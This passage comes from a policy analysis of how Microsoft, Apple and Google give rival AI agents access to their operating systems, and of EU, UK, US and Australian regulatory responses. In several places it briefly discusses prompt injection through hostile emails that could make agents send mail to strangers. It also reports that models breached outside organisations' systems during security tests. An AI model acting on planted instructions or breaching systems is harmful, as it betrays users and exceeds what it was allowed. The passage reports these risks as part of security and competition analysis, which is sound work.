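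There are some signs that Microsoft treats its own agents and rivals' agents equally. Copilot Actions had to work in the agent workspace under a restricted account, like any other agent that used the workspace. Microsoft also offers rivals the same containers it uses for GitHub Copilot. A rival coding agent could copy the arrangement in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, in which the agent runs in the user's session and only its tool calls and generated code go into containers.

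Copilot's next features will be a better test of parity between Copilot and its rivals. At the October event, Microsoft announced "hybrid intelligence" for its Copilot+ PCs, which have chips for running AI. With the user's permission, Copilot will be able to use local files and a record of the user's recent activity, organise files, and troubleshoot the computer. Microsoft expected to start releasing these features in the following months. A rival could try to build its own record by watching the screen constantly, but this would use more power and look much more alarming in a permission prompt. For parity, Microsoft would have to offer rivals the same record, with the same permission prompt.

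Using the same Windows prompts for Copilot and rival agents would not guarantee equal access, because those prompts do not apply to mail that Copilot gets from Microsoft's cloud. Rivals can connect to the same mailboxes if the user or the employer agrees, but Microsoft also sets the terms of that connection. A regulator would therefore have to compare every step from setting up a new PC to having an agent move a meeting, including sign-ins, employer approvals and Windows prompts.

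### Copilot's presets and its actual use

Microsoft's defaults on Windows PCs favor Copilot. The Copilot key has appeared on new keyboards since 2024, and Windows lets users reassign it only to apps that are signed and packaged in Microsoft's format. Copilot comes with new PCs and has a place on the taskbar. In autumn 2025 Microsoft began automatically installing its Microsoft 365 Copilot app on PCs that had its desktop office programs, except in the European Economic Area. The experimental developer terminal Microsoft released in June 2026 opens with GitHub Copilot by default, though users can choose another agent.

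These presets have not made Copilot the most widely used AI assistant. In July 2025 Microsoft said its Copilot apps had passed 100 million monthly users. Within days OpenAI said ChatGPT had nearly 700 million weekly users. The gap was wider than these figures show, because a weekly count can miss people who use ChatGPT less than once a week, and Microsoft's figure covered several products on several kinds of device.

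In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3% of its more than 450 million commercial subscriptions to its office software. The share is low partly because the paid version costs extra. But a survey by Recon Analytics, a US research firm, found that even among people who already paid for an AI service, the share who called Copilot their main tool fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026.

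These figures are the most direct evidence that being the default on personal computers is not enough to beat a product that people prefer. They also fit the search experiment, since hundreds of millions of people had already tried ChatGPT and need only a browser to open it.

This test is limited because, for most of this period, Copilot on Windows was mainly a chatbot. Its presets made it easier to open, but it could do little on the computer that ChatGPT could not. The lock-in argument depends more on access, and Microsoft has not yet combined default placement with access that rivals lack. If only Copilot had access to the record of recent activity, past figures would be a poor guide to how many people would switch to it.

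Microsoft is now trying to make Copilot more than a button. *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) calls the September 2026 redesign a strategic reset that unifies the assistant. At Ignite, Nadella described Copilot as the "new OS for work" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*), and Microsoft put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside it. People who write and calculate inside Copilot have less reason to open a rival, regardless of what is on the taskbar. This strategy relies more on Microsoft's office software than on Windows, and has little to do with operating system permissions.

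### The law on Windows

The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars Microsoft from reserving Windows features for Copilot. The European Commission designated Windows under the act in September 2023, so the act's interoperability duty, Article 6(7), requires Microsoft to give rivals free use of the Windows features that its own services use. The Commission has not designated Copilot, but the duty still applies because Windows is designated. If Copilot gets its record of recent activity from a Windows feature, a rival can request the same feature through a form Microsoft provides.

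The integrity exception would allow Microsoft to keep measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect Windows. A rule requiring every agent to be signed would have a good chance of qualifying. Exempting Copilot from prompts that rivals had to show would be much harder to defend, since Microsoft would have to explain why its own agent was safe without them. The duty covers only what a company reaches through the operating system, so a mailbox in Microsoft's cloud probably falls outside it.

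Microsoft already treats Europe differently in its automatic installation of the Copilot app and in Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen. Recall users in the European Economic Area can export those pictures to other companies' apps. Exporting is clumsier than giving a rival agent direct access, but it shows that European rules can open up data that would otherwise stay with Microsoft.

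The UK has no equivalent duty for Windows yet. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority said it would investigate from May whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software, including Windows, its office programs and Copilot. This status would let the authority impose rules on how Microsoft treats rivals, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing. The law normally allows nine months for the investigation, so a decision would be due in early 2027.

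The U.S. Federal Trade Commission opened a broad antitrust inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. By February 2026 it was formally demanding information from Microsoft's competitors about the company's software licensing and its bundling of AI, security and identity products with Windows and Office. Such demands gather evidence and do not allege wrongdoing. The questions focus more on what Microsoft sells together than on what rival agents can access on a PC, so even a successful case might not change those agents' permissions.

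Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 in a consumer protection case, alleging that it misled about 2.7 million subscribers when it added Copilot to its office software plans for home users and raised the price. The regulator said Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot, which customers discovered only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to those who moved to the cheaper plan.

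## AI agents on the Mac and the iPhone

Apple controls both macOS and iOS but treats rival agents very differently on each. A Mac user can let another company's agent read the screen and operate other programs. The iPhone has no permission that allows this, and only Apple's Siri can act across apps. Because Apple wrote both sets of rules, comparing them helps test how far security explains the stricter set.

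### How a rival agent gets to act on a Mac

A user who wants a rival agent to move Thursday's meeting can download it from its maker's website. macOS checks that the developer has signed the agent and had Apple scan it for malware. Users could once override a failed check by Control-clicking the program. Since macOS Sequoia in 2024, they have had to approve it in the system settings (iDrop News, *Is macOS Sequoia’s Privacy Focus Becoming Overbearing?*).

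Installing the agent gives it much less access than it would have on Windows. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) lists more than twenty kinds of data, devices and features that macOS protects separately. These matter most to an agent:

| Permission | What it allows | Use in the meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| Calendars | Reading and changing appointments | Checking Friday afternoon |
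| Screen recording | Seeing what is on the display | Reading the colleague's email |
| Accessibility | Operating other programs' buttons and text boxes | Clicking "Reply" and typing |
| Automation | Sending commands to a particular program | Telling the mail program to send the reply |
| Files and folders | Opening files in places such as Documents | Attaching the agenda |
| Full Disk Access | Reading almost everything stored on the Mac | Searching years of old mail |

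No agent needs all of these permissions for this task. One that works through the screen needs accessibility and screen recording, while one that sends commands to the mail program needs only automation. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its computer control needs accessibility, screen recording and permission to send clicks and keystrokes. If a permission is missing, the agent stops and waits for the user to confirm before it tries again.

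Users can grant some permissions with one click, but accessibility access takes more steps. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* describes an alert that sends the user to the privacy settings, where they have to switch the permission on.

Apple has also experimented with asking users to renew permissions. In test versions of Sequoia, macOS asked users every week whether a program could keep recording the screen. MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) reports that Apple made the prompts monthly before the release, then less frequent still for programs that people used regularly. People had quickly tired of the weekly prompts, and a prompt that people approve out of irritation doesn't protect them much.

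Despite these hurdles, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude both work on the Mac with permissions of this kind. Agents such as Meta's Muse search mail, messages and photos and control other programs, according to Bergmann (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2*. On 19 November 2026, Google gave Gemini's paying users a feature that controls Mac programs, local files and browsers, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*.

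### What Apple changed in 2026

Apple tightened several of these rules in macOS 27 (Golden Gate), which it released in autumn 2026. macOS used to ask the user when a program tried to read another developer's app data. Now it refuses without asking, and the user has to find the entry in the privacy settings to allow access, according to Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. An agent that looked for the colleague's message in a mail program's own files could fail this way without the user learning why.

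Apple also reduced employers' control. Employers could previously give a program accessibility access on their staff's Macs without the employee doing anything. Early test versions of macOS 27 removed this ability, and makers of security software complained on Apple's developer forum, in the thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. An Apple engineer replied, "We really want the user to be in control here." Later test versions accepted employers' settings again but let the employee switch the permission off. Microsoft, by contrast, is giving administrators more power over which agents their staff can use.

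The biggest change concerns Full Disk Access, a permission Apple says it created for backup programs. In October 2026, Apple warned that some developers were using it in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history. *Apple says it's tightening macOS privacy controls* (Miller, 2026) links the warning to the number of AI agents asking for the permission. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the warning also came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Those tests ran without some of the safeguards in the companies' products, so they are weak evidence of how the agents people install on a Mac behave.

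Apple put the new rules into a test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. Tsai (2026), a Mac developer, went through the steps in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. The user has to add the agent to a list by hand, and macOS then suggests choosing particular folders. To give the agent access to everything, the user instead picks "Bypass System Protections", clicks a red button for each type of data at risk, turns the access on, enters a password and confirms once more. A red stop sign then stays next to the agent's name in the settings.

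Apple also split up the permission to control other programs. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, reports that a single switch in macOS 27.2 lets an agent send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and operate any program. In 27.3 the user can allow control of Mail but not Messages, for example, or make an agent ask every time. An indicator appears in the menu bar while one program controls another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that makers of backup and assistive software can apply to keep the simpler process for new users, but agents are not on the list of eligible software.

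Choosing which folders and programs an agent can reach improves safety and is close to what the six cyber security agencies recommended in May. An agent that can reach only the calendar and Mail cannot leak tax returns. But Tsai notes that there is no read-only option, so an agent with control of Mail could still follow instructions in a hostile email and write to a stranger, as it could from inside one of Microsoft's containers.

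The effect on rivals is mixed. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, complained that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended and had got "some new scary alerts" instead. In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (2026), the technology journalist Viticci expects people wary of Meta or OpenAI to be more willing to try their agents if they can confine them to a few folders. Permissions that users have already granted stay valid, which favours the agents that people installed early, because anyone launching a new one has to persuade every customer to go through the full sequence.

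Apple seems to be responding to criticism. Tsai's main objection was that a program could not ask for the folders it needed or find out which ones it had been given. Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that by 4 December Apple had added Private Folders, a feature that lets a program request specific sensitive folders. Version 27.3 was still in testing then, so most Mac users had not yet seen any of this.

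### Whether Siri gets the same warnings

Siri AI, the much more capable version of Siri that Apple introduced in 2026, can access about as much of a Mac as a program with Full Disk Access. But Viticci reports that it doesn't go through the same permission steps or appear in the Full Disk Access settings. He has some sympathy with the argument that this is convenient for Apple, though he still prefers the new system to the old one.

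A hostile email could manipulate Siri AI as well as Claude, because both can read the user's mail. If users need a red button for each type of data before Claude can search their mail, they have some reason to see a similar warning about Siri. The French and Italian competition authorities objected to much the same imbalance in Apple's tracking prompts. Apple could answer that Mac users already trust it with everything on their computers, so asking permission for macOS to read files it stores would be pointless. That is a fair reply to concerns about dishonest developers, but it doesn't address the risk from hostile emails.

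### What an iPhone app cannot do

The iPhone's sandbox prevents an ordinary app from pressing buttons in other apps and lets it see the whole screen only while the user is sharing it. A rival agent could therefore draft the reply about Friday, but unless it had its own connection to the mailbox, the user would have to paste the reply into the mail app.

| Capability | Rival agent on a Mac | Rival agent on an iPhone | Siri AI on an iPhone |
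|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | With permission | With permission | Yes |
| See the screen | With permission | Only while the user shares it | Yes |
| Operate other apps | With permission | No | Through commands that apps provide |
| Quick invocation | Keyboard shortcut | Action button, or side button in Japan | Side button or wake word |

Japan is an exception because of a smartphone competition law it passed in 2024. Since the law took full effect in December 2025, iPhone users there have been able to set the side button to open another company's voice assistant. Apple evidently could allow this in other countries but has chosen not to.

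### What Siri can do

Siri operates other apps through Apple's App Intents framework. A developer describes an action in the app's code, such as "send a message", and lists the details it needs, such as a recipient and text. The operating system reads these descriptions when the user installs the app. When someone asks Siri to tell a colleague that Friday works, Siri's model picks the matching action and fills in the details, and the operating system runs the app's own code. Developers can also label what is on the screen, so that Siri can identify which colleague "her" refers to.

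Siri can do only what an app's developer has offered, which is safer than letting an agent click around the screen, but some risk remains. A developer can make an action pause for the user's confirmation. In the forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an app could also declare how risky an action is, so that the system would stop the model from taking it on its own. It would be sensible for the system to enforce this for actions such as deleting an account.

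Apple has reserved the iPhone's best position for Siri AI, which was still fairly limited in late 2026 and could not yet make full use of it. On 3 November, Apple let all developers start testing Siri AI in their apps, with custom actions and multi-step "skills", but it will not accept such apps in the App Store until spring, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reports a similar wait before Siri AI gets more control of Apple's own apps.

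The model behind Siri AI comes largely from Google, a competitor. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of AI models on Gemini. Apple said the models would run on its devices and its own private servers, so Google would not get users' requests. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a Gemini-based model would power Siri in iOS 27.

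The deal makes it harder to treat Siri as inherently more trustworthy than its rivals. How well an agent resists prompt injection depends heavily on how its model was trained, and Siri's model now shares a foundation with the one behind Google's agent. But Apple does its own further training and controls the system around the model, which may matter more.

### Other assistants inside Siri

Apple has let Siri users pass questions to ChatGPT since late 2024. In the new Siri app, users start with Siri but can quickly switch to ChatGPT, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026).

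Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported in March that Apple planned to let other assistants into Siri with iOS 27, ending ChatGPT's special position. *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (Pritchard, 2026) noted that Apple did not mention the feature, called Extensions, when it presented iOS 27 in June. In September, someone found unannounced code that would let Claude appear in Siri as ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). The code shows that Apple has built something, but Apple may not release it.

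Even if Apple lets rival chatbots integrate with Siri, Extensions would only let users send them requests, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). Claude, for example, could answer a question about a meeting but apparently couldn't reschedule it. Apple has a reason to allow this access because it earns a commission on AI subscriptions that people buy through the App Store, and Bloomberg expected it to profit from the change.

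xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. It argued that ChatGPT's exclusive place in Siri, together with Apple's treatment of rival chatbots in the App Store, illegally shut out competitors such as its own Grok. The judge let the case go ahead that autumn without ruling on its merits. It is unclear how far it had progressed by late 2026. Opening Siri to everyone would weaken xAI's case for a court order, though not any claim for past losses.

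The US government's case against Apple is broader and only indirectly concerns assistants. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in New Jersey in March 2024, alleging that Apple protects an illegal smartphone monopoly by restricting products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone, such as cloud gaming apps, rival smartwatches and "super apps" that contain many smaller services. An agent that worked equally well on any phone would also make it easier to leave. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides began gathering evidence, which usually takes years in cases of this size. The case appears not to have gone to trial by late 2026.

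### What Apple withholds in Europe

European law also treats the two systems differently. The European Commission designated iOS under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023 and iPadOS in April 2024, so the act's interoperability duty covers both. It has not designated macOS. The Mac probably has fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users required for the act to presume that a service is a gatekeeper. iPadOS also fell short of the thresholds, but the Commission designated it after an investigation and could do the same with macOS. For now, the act does not require Apple to show the same warnings for Siri AI as for Claude on a Mac.

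In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not launch Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the act. Apple argues that opening its systems to other assistants would endanger users' privacy. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026), experts agreed that outside access could be dangerous, but some doubted that privacy was the main reason for Google's similar resistance.

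The delay covers the two designated systems but not the Mac. In October 2024, Apple similarly released its first set of AI features on Macs in the EU but kept them off iPhones and iPads there until the following spring. The pattern supports Apple's statement that the law caused the delay. It doesn't show that sharing access would be unsafe, since Apple already lets rival agents act on Macs.

Withholding Siri AI also shows a limit of parity as a remedy. Apple has to share only what its own services use, so if it offers Siri AI to no one in Europe, rivals gain no access there. European iPhone users lose a feature that people elsewhere have. Apple also loses something, but it may gain politically. Euronews' *The EU’s Digital Markets Act* (2026) observed that the delay had turned a debate among Brussels specialists into a consumer issue.

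### Apple's trusted agent

Apple has suggested another way to let rivals act on phones. On 13 May, Apple (2026) responded to the Commission's consultation on draft rules for Android, which do not bind Apple, with a filing that attacked the rules. In one paragraph, it proposed that rival assistants send their requests to a "trusted OS agent", an AI agent built into the operating system that would carry them out.

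In the meeting example, the user would call up ChatGPT as easily as Siri and ask it to handle the colleague's email. ChatGPT would ask the system's agent to check Friday afternoon and send a reply. The system's agent would decide whether the request was safe and reflected what the user wanted, then carry it out and report back. Apple argues that developers could then compete on the quality of their AI and their subject expertise, without needing privileged access to the phone.

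This would protect users from a dishonest or careless assistant. In its filing, Apple warns about apps that seem helpful but copy the user's messages, and about fake login windows that appear on top of a banking app. An assistant that can only send requests could do much less of either. The check would also sit outside the rival's model, where Dziemian and colleagues recommend putting limits.

The protection has two weak points. The trusted agent would itself be an AI model reading strangers' emails, so a hostile message could deceive it too. To show how attackers turn AI systems against users, Apple cites flaws in the products of two other operating system owners, Microsoft's Copilot and a Google cloud platform. The trusted agent would also need the user's request. If only ChatGPT received it, the trusted agent would have to rely on ChatGPT's account, unless the system captured the request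 as well.

The effect on competition is more troubling. Every rival assistant on the phone would depend on Apple's agent to get anything done. If Apple's agent picked the wrong Friday, users would probably blame ChatGPT. If it could not yet control some app, no rival could either, however good its model. Passing each step through a second model would add delay. Apple would also see what its rivals' customers asked for. Even without bad faith, Apple would have little reason to fix these problems quickly, because Siri looks better when a rival's agent works slightly worse.

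Refusals by an AI model that judges whether a request might cause harm would be hard to challenge. The model can produce different results for the same request from one day to the next, and outsiders would struggle to tell caution from favouritism. When a Mac blocks a program because the user has not granted a permission, anyone can repeat the test and get the same result.

A less restrictive version would let rival assistants call the commands in App Intents directly. The system would apply fixed rules about which apps each assistant may use and ask the user to confirm risky actions, much as Windows does with its agent connectors. The rival assistant would still not have access to the whole mailbox or the screen, but its own model would decide what to do. This design would give less protection against an assistant that misused commands the user had approved.

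Apple could also make its proposal more credible by sending Siri through the same trusted agent. In its outline, Apple promises rivals equivalent ways for users to call them up and equivalent places on the screen, but it does not commit to having Siri reach other apps by the same route.

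## The European Union's order to open Android to rival assistants

Apple proposed its trusted agent in response to a draft order that the European Commission wrote for Google. The Commission adopted the final order, in case DMA.100220, on 16 July 2026. It is the most detailed attempt so far to set out what an operating system's owner must let rival agents do. It covers phones and tablets that run Google's Android, which about 60% of mobile users in Europe use.

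The order applies the Digital Markets Act's interoperability duty, Article 6(7). Neither that duty nor its integrity exception includes technical detail, so the act also provides for specification proceedings, in which the European Commission works out detailed measures for one company. The Commission has six months to finish, according to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. It opened the Android proceedings on 27 January and published draft measures on 27 April.

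The measures bind Google, but the Commission did not accuse it of breaking the law. Specification proceedings cannot lead to a fine, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains, so punishing Google for ignoring the measures would take a separate investigation. The advantage of these proceedings is that they are faster than ordinary competition cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld Google's fine in the 2018 Android case only on 2 July 2026, eight years after the Commission imposed it, according to the court's *Google Android* (2026). Bruegel argues that AI services need rules set in advance because ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

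### What Gemini could do that rivals could not

Android users could already install ChatGPT or Claude. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use such apps on Android every day. But these apps run inside Android's sandbox, while Google gave Gemini deep access.

According to the European Commission, this allowed Gemini to draft an email and send it through the user's mail app, or to order a meal by opening a delivery app, picking the dish and filling in the address. If the user's partner asked about a flight in a chat, a feature called Magic Cue could find the flight number in the user's mail and suggest it. Rival assistants could not offer any of this. If a user asked a rival to move Thursday's meeting, it could write the reply, but the user had to send it.

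Only Google's own services could use Computer Control, Android's tool for screen automation. According to ProPakistani's *EU Says Android Should Be Able to Launch Any Rival AI* (2026), only the default assistant could use AppSearch, the phone's central store of app data. A user who wanted ChatGPT to search it would therefore have had to stop using Gemini as the default.

### The 11 features

The order covers 11 Android features in the four groups that an agent needs: invocation, context, actions and resources.

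| Group | Feature | What a rival gains | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Users can open it with the gesture that opens Google's Circle to Search | No |
| Invocation | Wake word | It can respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central app data | It can search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
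| Context | Context-aware intelligence | It can make suggestions unprompted, based on the screen or location | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | It can receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | It can call apps' commands, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | It can operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
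| Actions | System integration | It can change settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Android's on-device models | It can use Gemini Nano with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | It can run them under the same conditions as Google's models | No |
| Resources | Background execution | It can keep working under the same rules as Google's apps | No |

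With these features, a rival assistant could handle the whole meeting task. Structured integration still depends on the commands that each app's developer offers, but the order requires Google to offer them for some of the most useful apps: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Other companies can still withhold their commands, as Tencent and Alibaba withheld their apps from Doubao in China. Screen automation might let a rival use those apps anyway, since the Commission's explanation mentions only the user's consent for it, but it is unclear whether an app's developer could refuse.

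### Equal access, without a fee or the default position

Google must provide all of this free of charge and make it work as well for rivals as for its own services. It may not make rivals' users go through unnecessarily awkward settings or extra steps. It must also document the features, let developers test them and help with technical problems. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals that function at the same time as Gemini.

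These quality rules matter because an owner that cannot charge rivals for access has a reason to degrade it. The Commission will monitor Google particularly closely for two years, during which Google must report regularly on its progress.

Google also must not reserve access for the default assistant. A user could keep Gemini as the default and still let Claude search the phone's app data, so being the default would give an assistant less of an advantage in what it can do. But phone makers can still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for that position. The experiments on search engines suggest such placement will continue to influence which assistant people use.

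The order applies to Android phones from every manufacturer. Google cannot pass the work on to manufacturers, and they don't have to add hardware. For example, a phone without the chip needed to listen for a wake word doesn't have to support one.

Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026) suggests that Google might comply by reducing Gemini in the EU to the privileges of an ordinary app, instead of giving rivals more access. It also predicts that new AI features will reach European Android users late or never, because Google will have to prepare each one for rivals before releasing it. Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from European iPhones makes this a realistic worry. Google would find it harder to withhold Gemini's functions, though, because people already use them, whereas Apple only delayed a new product.

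### Who decides which assistants qualify

Any app can use the six features marked "No" in the table if the user consents. The other five let an assistant search across apps, anticipate the user's needs or act on the user's behalf, and Google may require apps to be certified before using them. The Commission calls certification an exceptional measure for sensitive features and bars Google from adding commercial conditions.

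The measures, analysed in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), require an assistant to be able to interpret what the user wants and act on it, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer may have to show that it keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and has procedures for testing the assistant's resilience. According to Bologa's *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (2026), Google's own services have to meet the same conditions.

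Examiners could disagree about what counts as adequate hardening, since attackers succeeded at least once against every model in the prompt injection competition. But a fixed list of technical tests would soon go out of date, and a developer can replace an assistant's model after it has passed. It therefore makes sense to examine how the developer works as well as the product. Bologa suggests tests that would make the criteria more concrete. An examiner could ask an assistant to rearrange a meeting, then give it a malicious invitation, try to send data to an unapproved service and withdraw its permission to read the calendar. Gemini would face the same tests.

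Either Google or an independent certifier can approve an assistant. Google and its critics disagree about how much control this leaves Google. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that certifiers could admit apps "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". According to Wolters Kluwer, paragraph 134 of the measures lets Google approve each certifier, revoke any certification and appoint the body that hears appeals. Under paragraph 131, Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant's access to the five restricted features if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices could cause users immediate harm.

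Google's complaint is therefore accurate only for the initial decision to admit an assistant. A certifier could admit an assistant that Google would have rejected, but Google chose the certifier and can act against the assistant afterwards. Kleidermacher and Liderman want Google and phone makers to keep the powers to approve, suspend and revoke, and the measures already give Google the last two.

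Users can also let a particular uncertified assistant use the restricted features on their own phones. This could be important for open-source agents whose volunteers have no time or money for a formal examination.

Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take at most four weeks, so a company that applied on the first day would have its answer about two months before 1 August 2027, the deadline for making the features work in Android 18. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

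### What changed after April

The Commission gave Google more room in the final order than in the draft.

| | Draft, April 2026 | Order, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 11 |
| Certification | None | Allowed for five features |
| Main deadline | Early 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Technical duties | Often to open a particular interface | More often to achieve a result |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all of them | Public versions of the final reports, and of others if the Commission asks |

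The shorter list makes little practical difference. The Commission no longer treats proactive suggestions as a separate feature, but context-aware intelligence includes them. Structured integration now includes access to Google's own apps.

The other changes make Google's compliance harder to check. For wake words, the draft told Google to create or open an interface through which developers could register the sound pattern the phone listens for. The final version requires only that developers be able to register it. Wolters Kluwer points out that outsiders can test a published interface and compare its behaviour with the documentation. If Google can choose how to reach the result, the Commission has to find out for itself whether rivals get what Gemini gets. Rivals will also see fewer of Google's progress reports, so they may not discover a problem until the feature is released.

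One argument for the looser wording is that a rule naming one interface can become useless when Google redesigns Android. Google could also comply with such a rule literally while offering rivals something inferior. But judging results takes more staff and expertise, and the Commission also has to supervise other gatekeepers.

### The contrast with the 2025 order to Apple

Certification also seems to conflict with the Commission's earlier interpretation of Article 6(7). In March 2025 the Commission ordered Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. Apple wanted to decide who could use those features. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission held that a gatekeeper cannot choose which companies benefit, and cannot justify a restriction merely by claiming that other companies are untrustworthy because they are not the gatekeeper.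 It described trust as "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control".

The Commission also interpreted the integrity exception narrowly. It found that EU lawmakers had considered allowing cyber security and data protection as justifications but chose integrity alone. Yet the Android order lets Google examine a developer's reputation and security procedures, which bear closely on whether the developer can be trusted. Wolters Kluwer calls this a blatant contradiction and thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission regards AI agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices.

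That explanation is convincing. A smartwatch that receives notifications might leak them, but a stranger's message can't easily make it send emails in the user's name. The contradiction is also smaller than it looks. In 2025 the Commission refused to let Apple decide privately whom to trust, whereas Google has to publish its criteria, apply them to its own services and let independent certifiers use them. Whether this is a real difference depends on how specific the terms Google publishes in 2027 are.

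Apple has gone to court to challenge the Commission's 2025 orders against it, arguing that the Commission exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). Apple could now cite the Android order as evidence that even the Commission accepts some vetting by the operating system's owner.

### Google's objections

Google wants to keep its existing arrangement, in which ordinary AI apps stay in the sandbox and phone makers offer deeper integration to AI companies they have vetted. Kleidermacher and Liderman describe this as a balance between openness and safety, and argue that Google and the phone makers have a stronger incentive to protect users than outside developers do.

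This is a reasonable point about scammers but a weaker one about OpenAI or Anthropic, which would lose customers if their agents leaked people's messages. The arrangement also requires a rival to reach an agreement with each phone maker. Some makers have their own assistants, and most in China turned ByteDance down. Users have no say in whether their phone's maker has made a deal with the developer of the assistant they want.

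Bologa adds that openness can improve privacy. Someone who dislikes Google's data practices might prefer an assistant that collects less data or works entirely on the phone, but that assistant needs the same calendar access as Google's to be useful.

Google's strongest objection concerns access to ambient data, which any app can request without certification. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that malware authors want this kind of continuous, hidden access to microphones and screens. According to Bologa, the Commission refused Google's request to restrict the six open features because rivals need only the access that Google's own services have. The Commission left Google free to ask again.

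The Commission's explanation requires the same conditions for consent and awareness as apply to Google, so Google could presumably show a prominent warning for rivals if Gemini's users saw it too. But equal treatment is a poor safeguard. Users may reasonably let Gemini listen after one prompt because they know who made it, but the same prompt would not stop a fake assistant built to steal passwords. An assistant can also steal a password just by reading the screen, so it is odd that the Commission allows certification for screen automation but not for ambient data.

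Google's identity check for Android developers should reduce this risk a little, though it doesn't cover what an app does. Allowing certification for ambient data would be a better fix and would add very little burden for large rivals if they were already applying for the other features.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also object to letting users waive certification, because scammers could talk people into it. The danger is real, but Google accepts a similar exception for apps from unregistered developers, with a 24-hour wait, and could propose a similar delay for uncertified assistants. The order forbids only unnecessary friction, and a delay that interrupts scams has a plausible purpose, although the Commission might object if Google imposed it on every rival.

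The post supports its warnings with fraud figures, including an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year. The estimate shows how much money attackers can make, but the fraud figures do not measure harm from assistants with deep access. Twelve security experts also signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they have relevant knowledge but may also have a financial interest in a stricter certification scheme.

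Google is also concerned that the order conflicts with European security law. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to minimize a product's exposure to attack, while the Android order lets more companies reach sensitive functions. The Commission answers that the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's data protection law still apply. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier had earlier given Apple a similar reply, that "nothing in the DMA requires companies to lower their privacy standards", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Apple challenges legality of Digital Markets Act before European General Court*. Companies must therefore obey both sets of rules, but the Commission's answer leaves open how Google should resolve a conflict between them.

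Some of those who asked for the order doubt that Google's restrictions ever had much to do with safety. The Commission consulted the developer who maintains the Android app for Home Assistant, an open-source home automation system, according to Home Assistant's *A big win for Android interoperability*. OSnews' *A big win for Android interoperability* quotes the developer, Timothy Nibeaudeau, as writing that Google "had no grounds for limiting Android interoperability in the first place". That goes too far, since an app that listens all day can drain the battery and record private conversations. But Nibeaudeau's main complaint was about wake words, and Google had already built a way for its own services to listen all day. It could have offered this to others under the same limits.

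### Apple's objections

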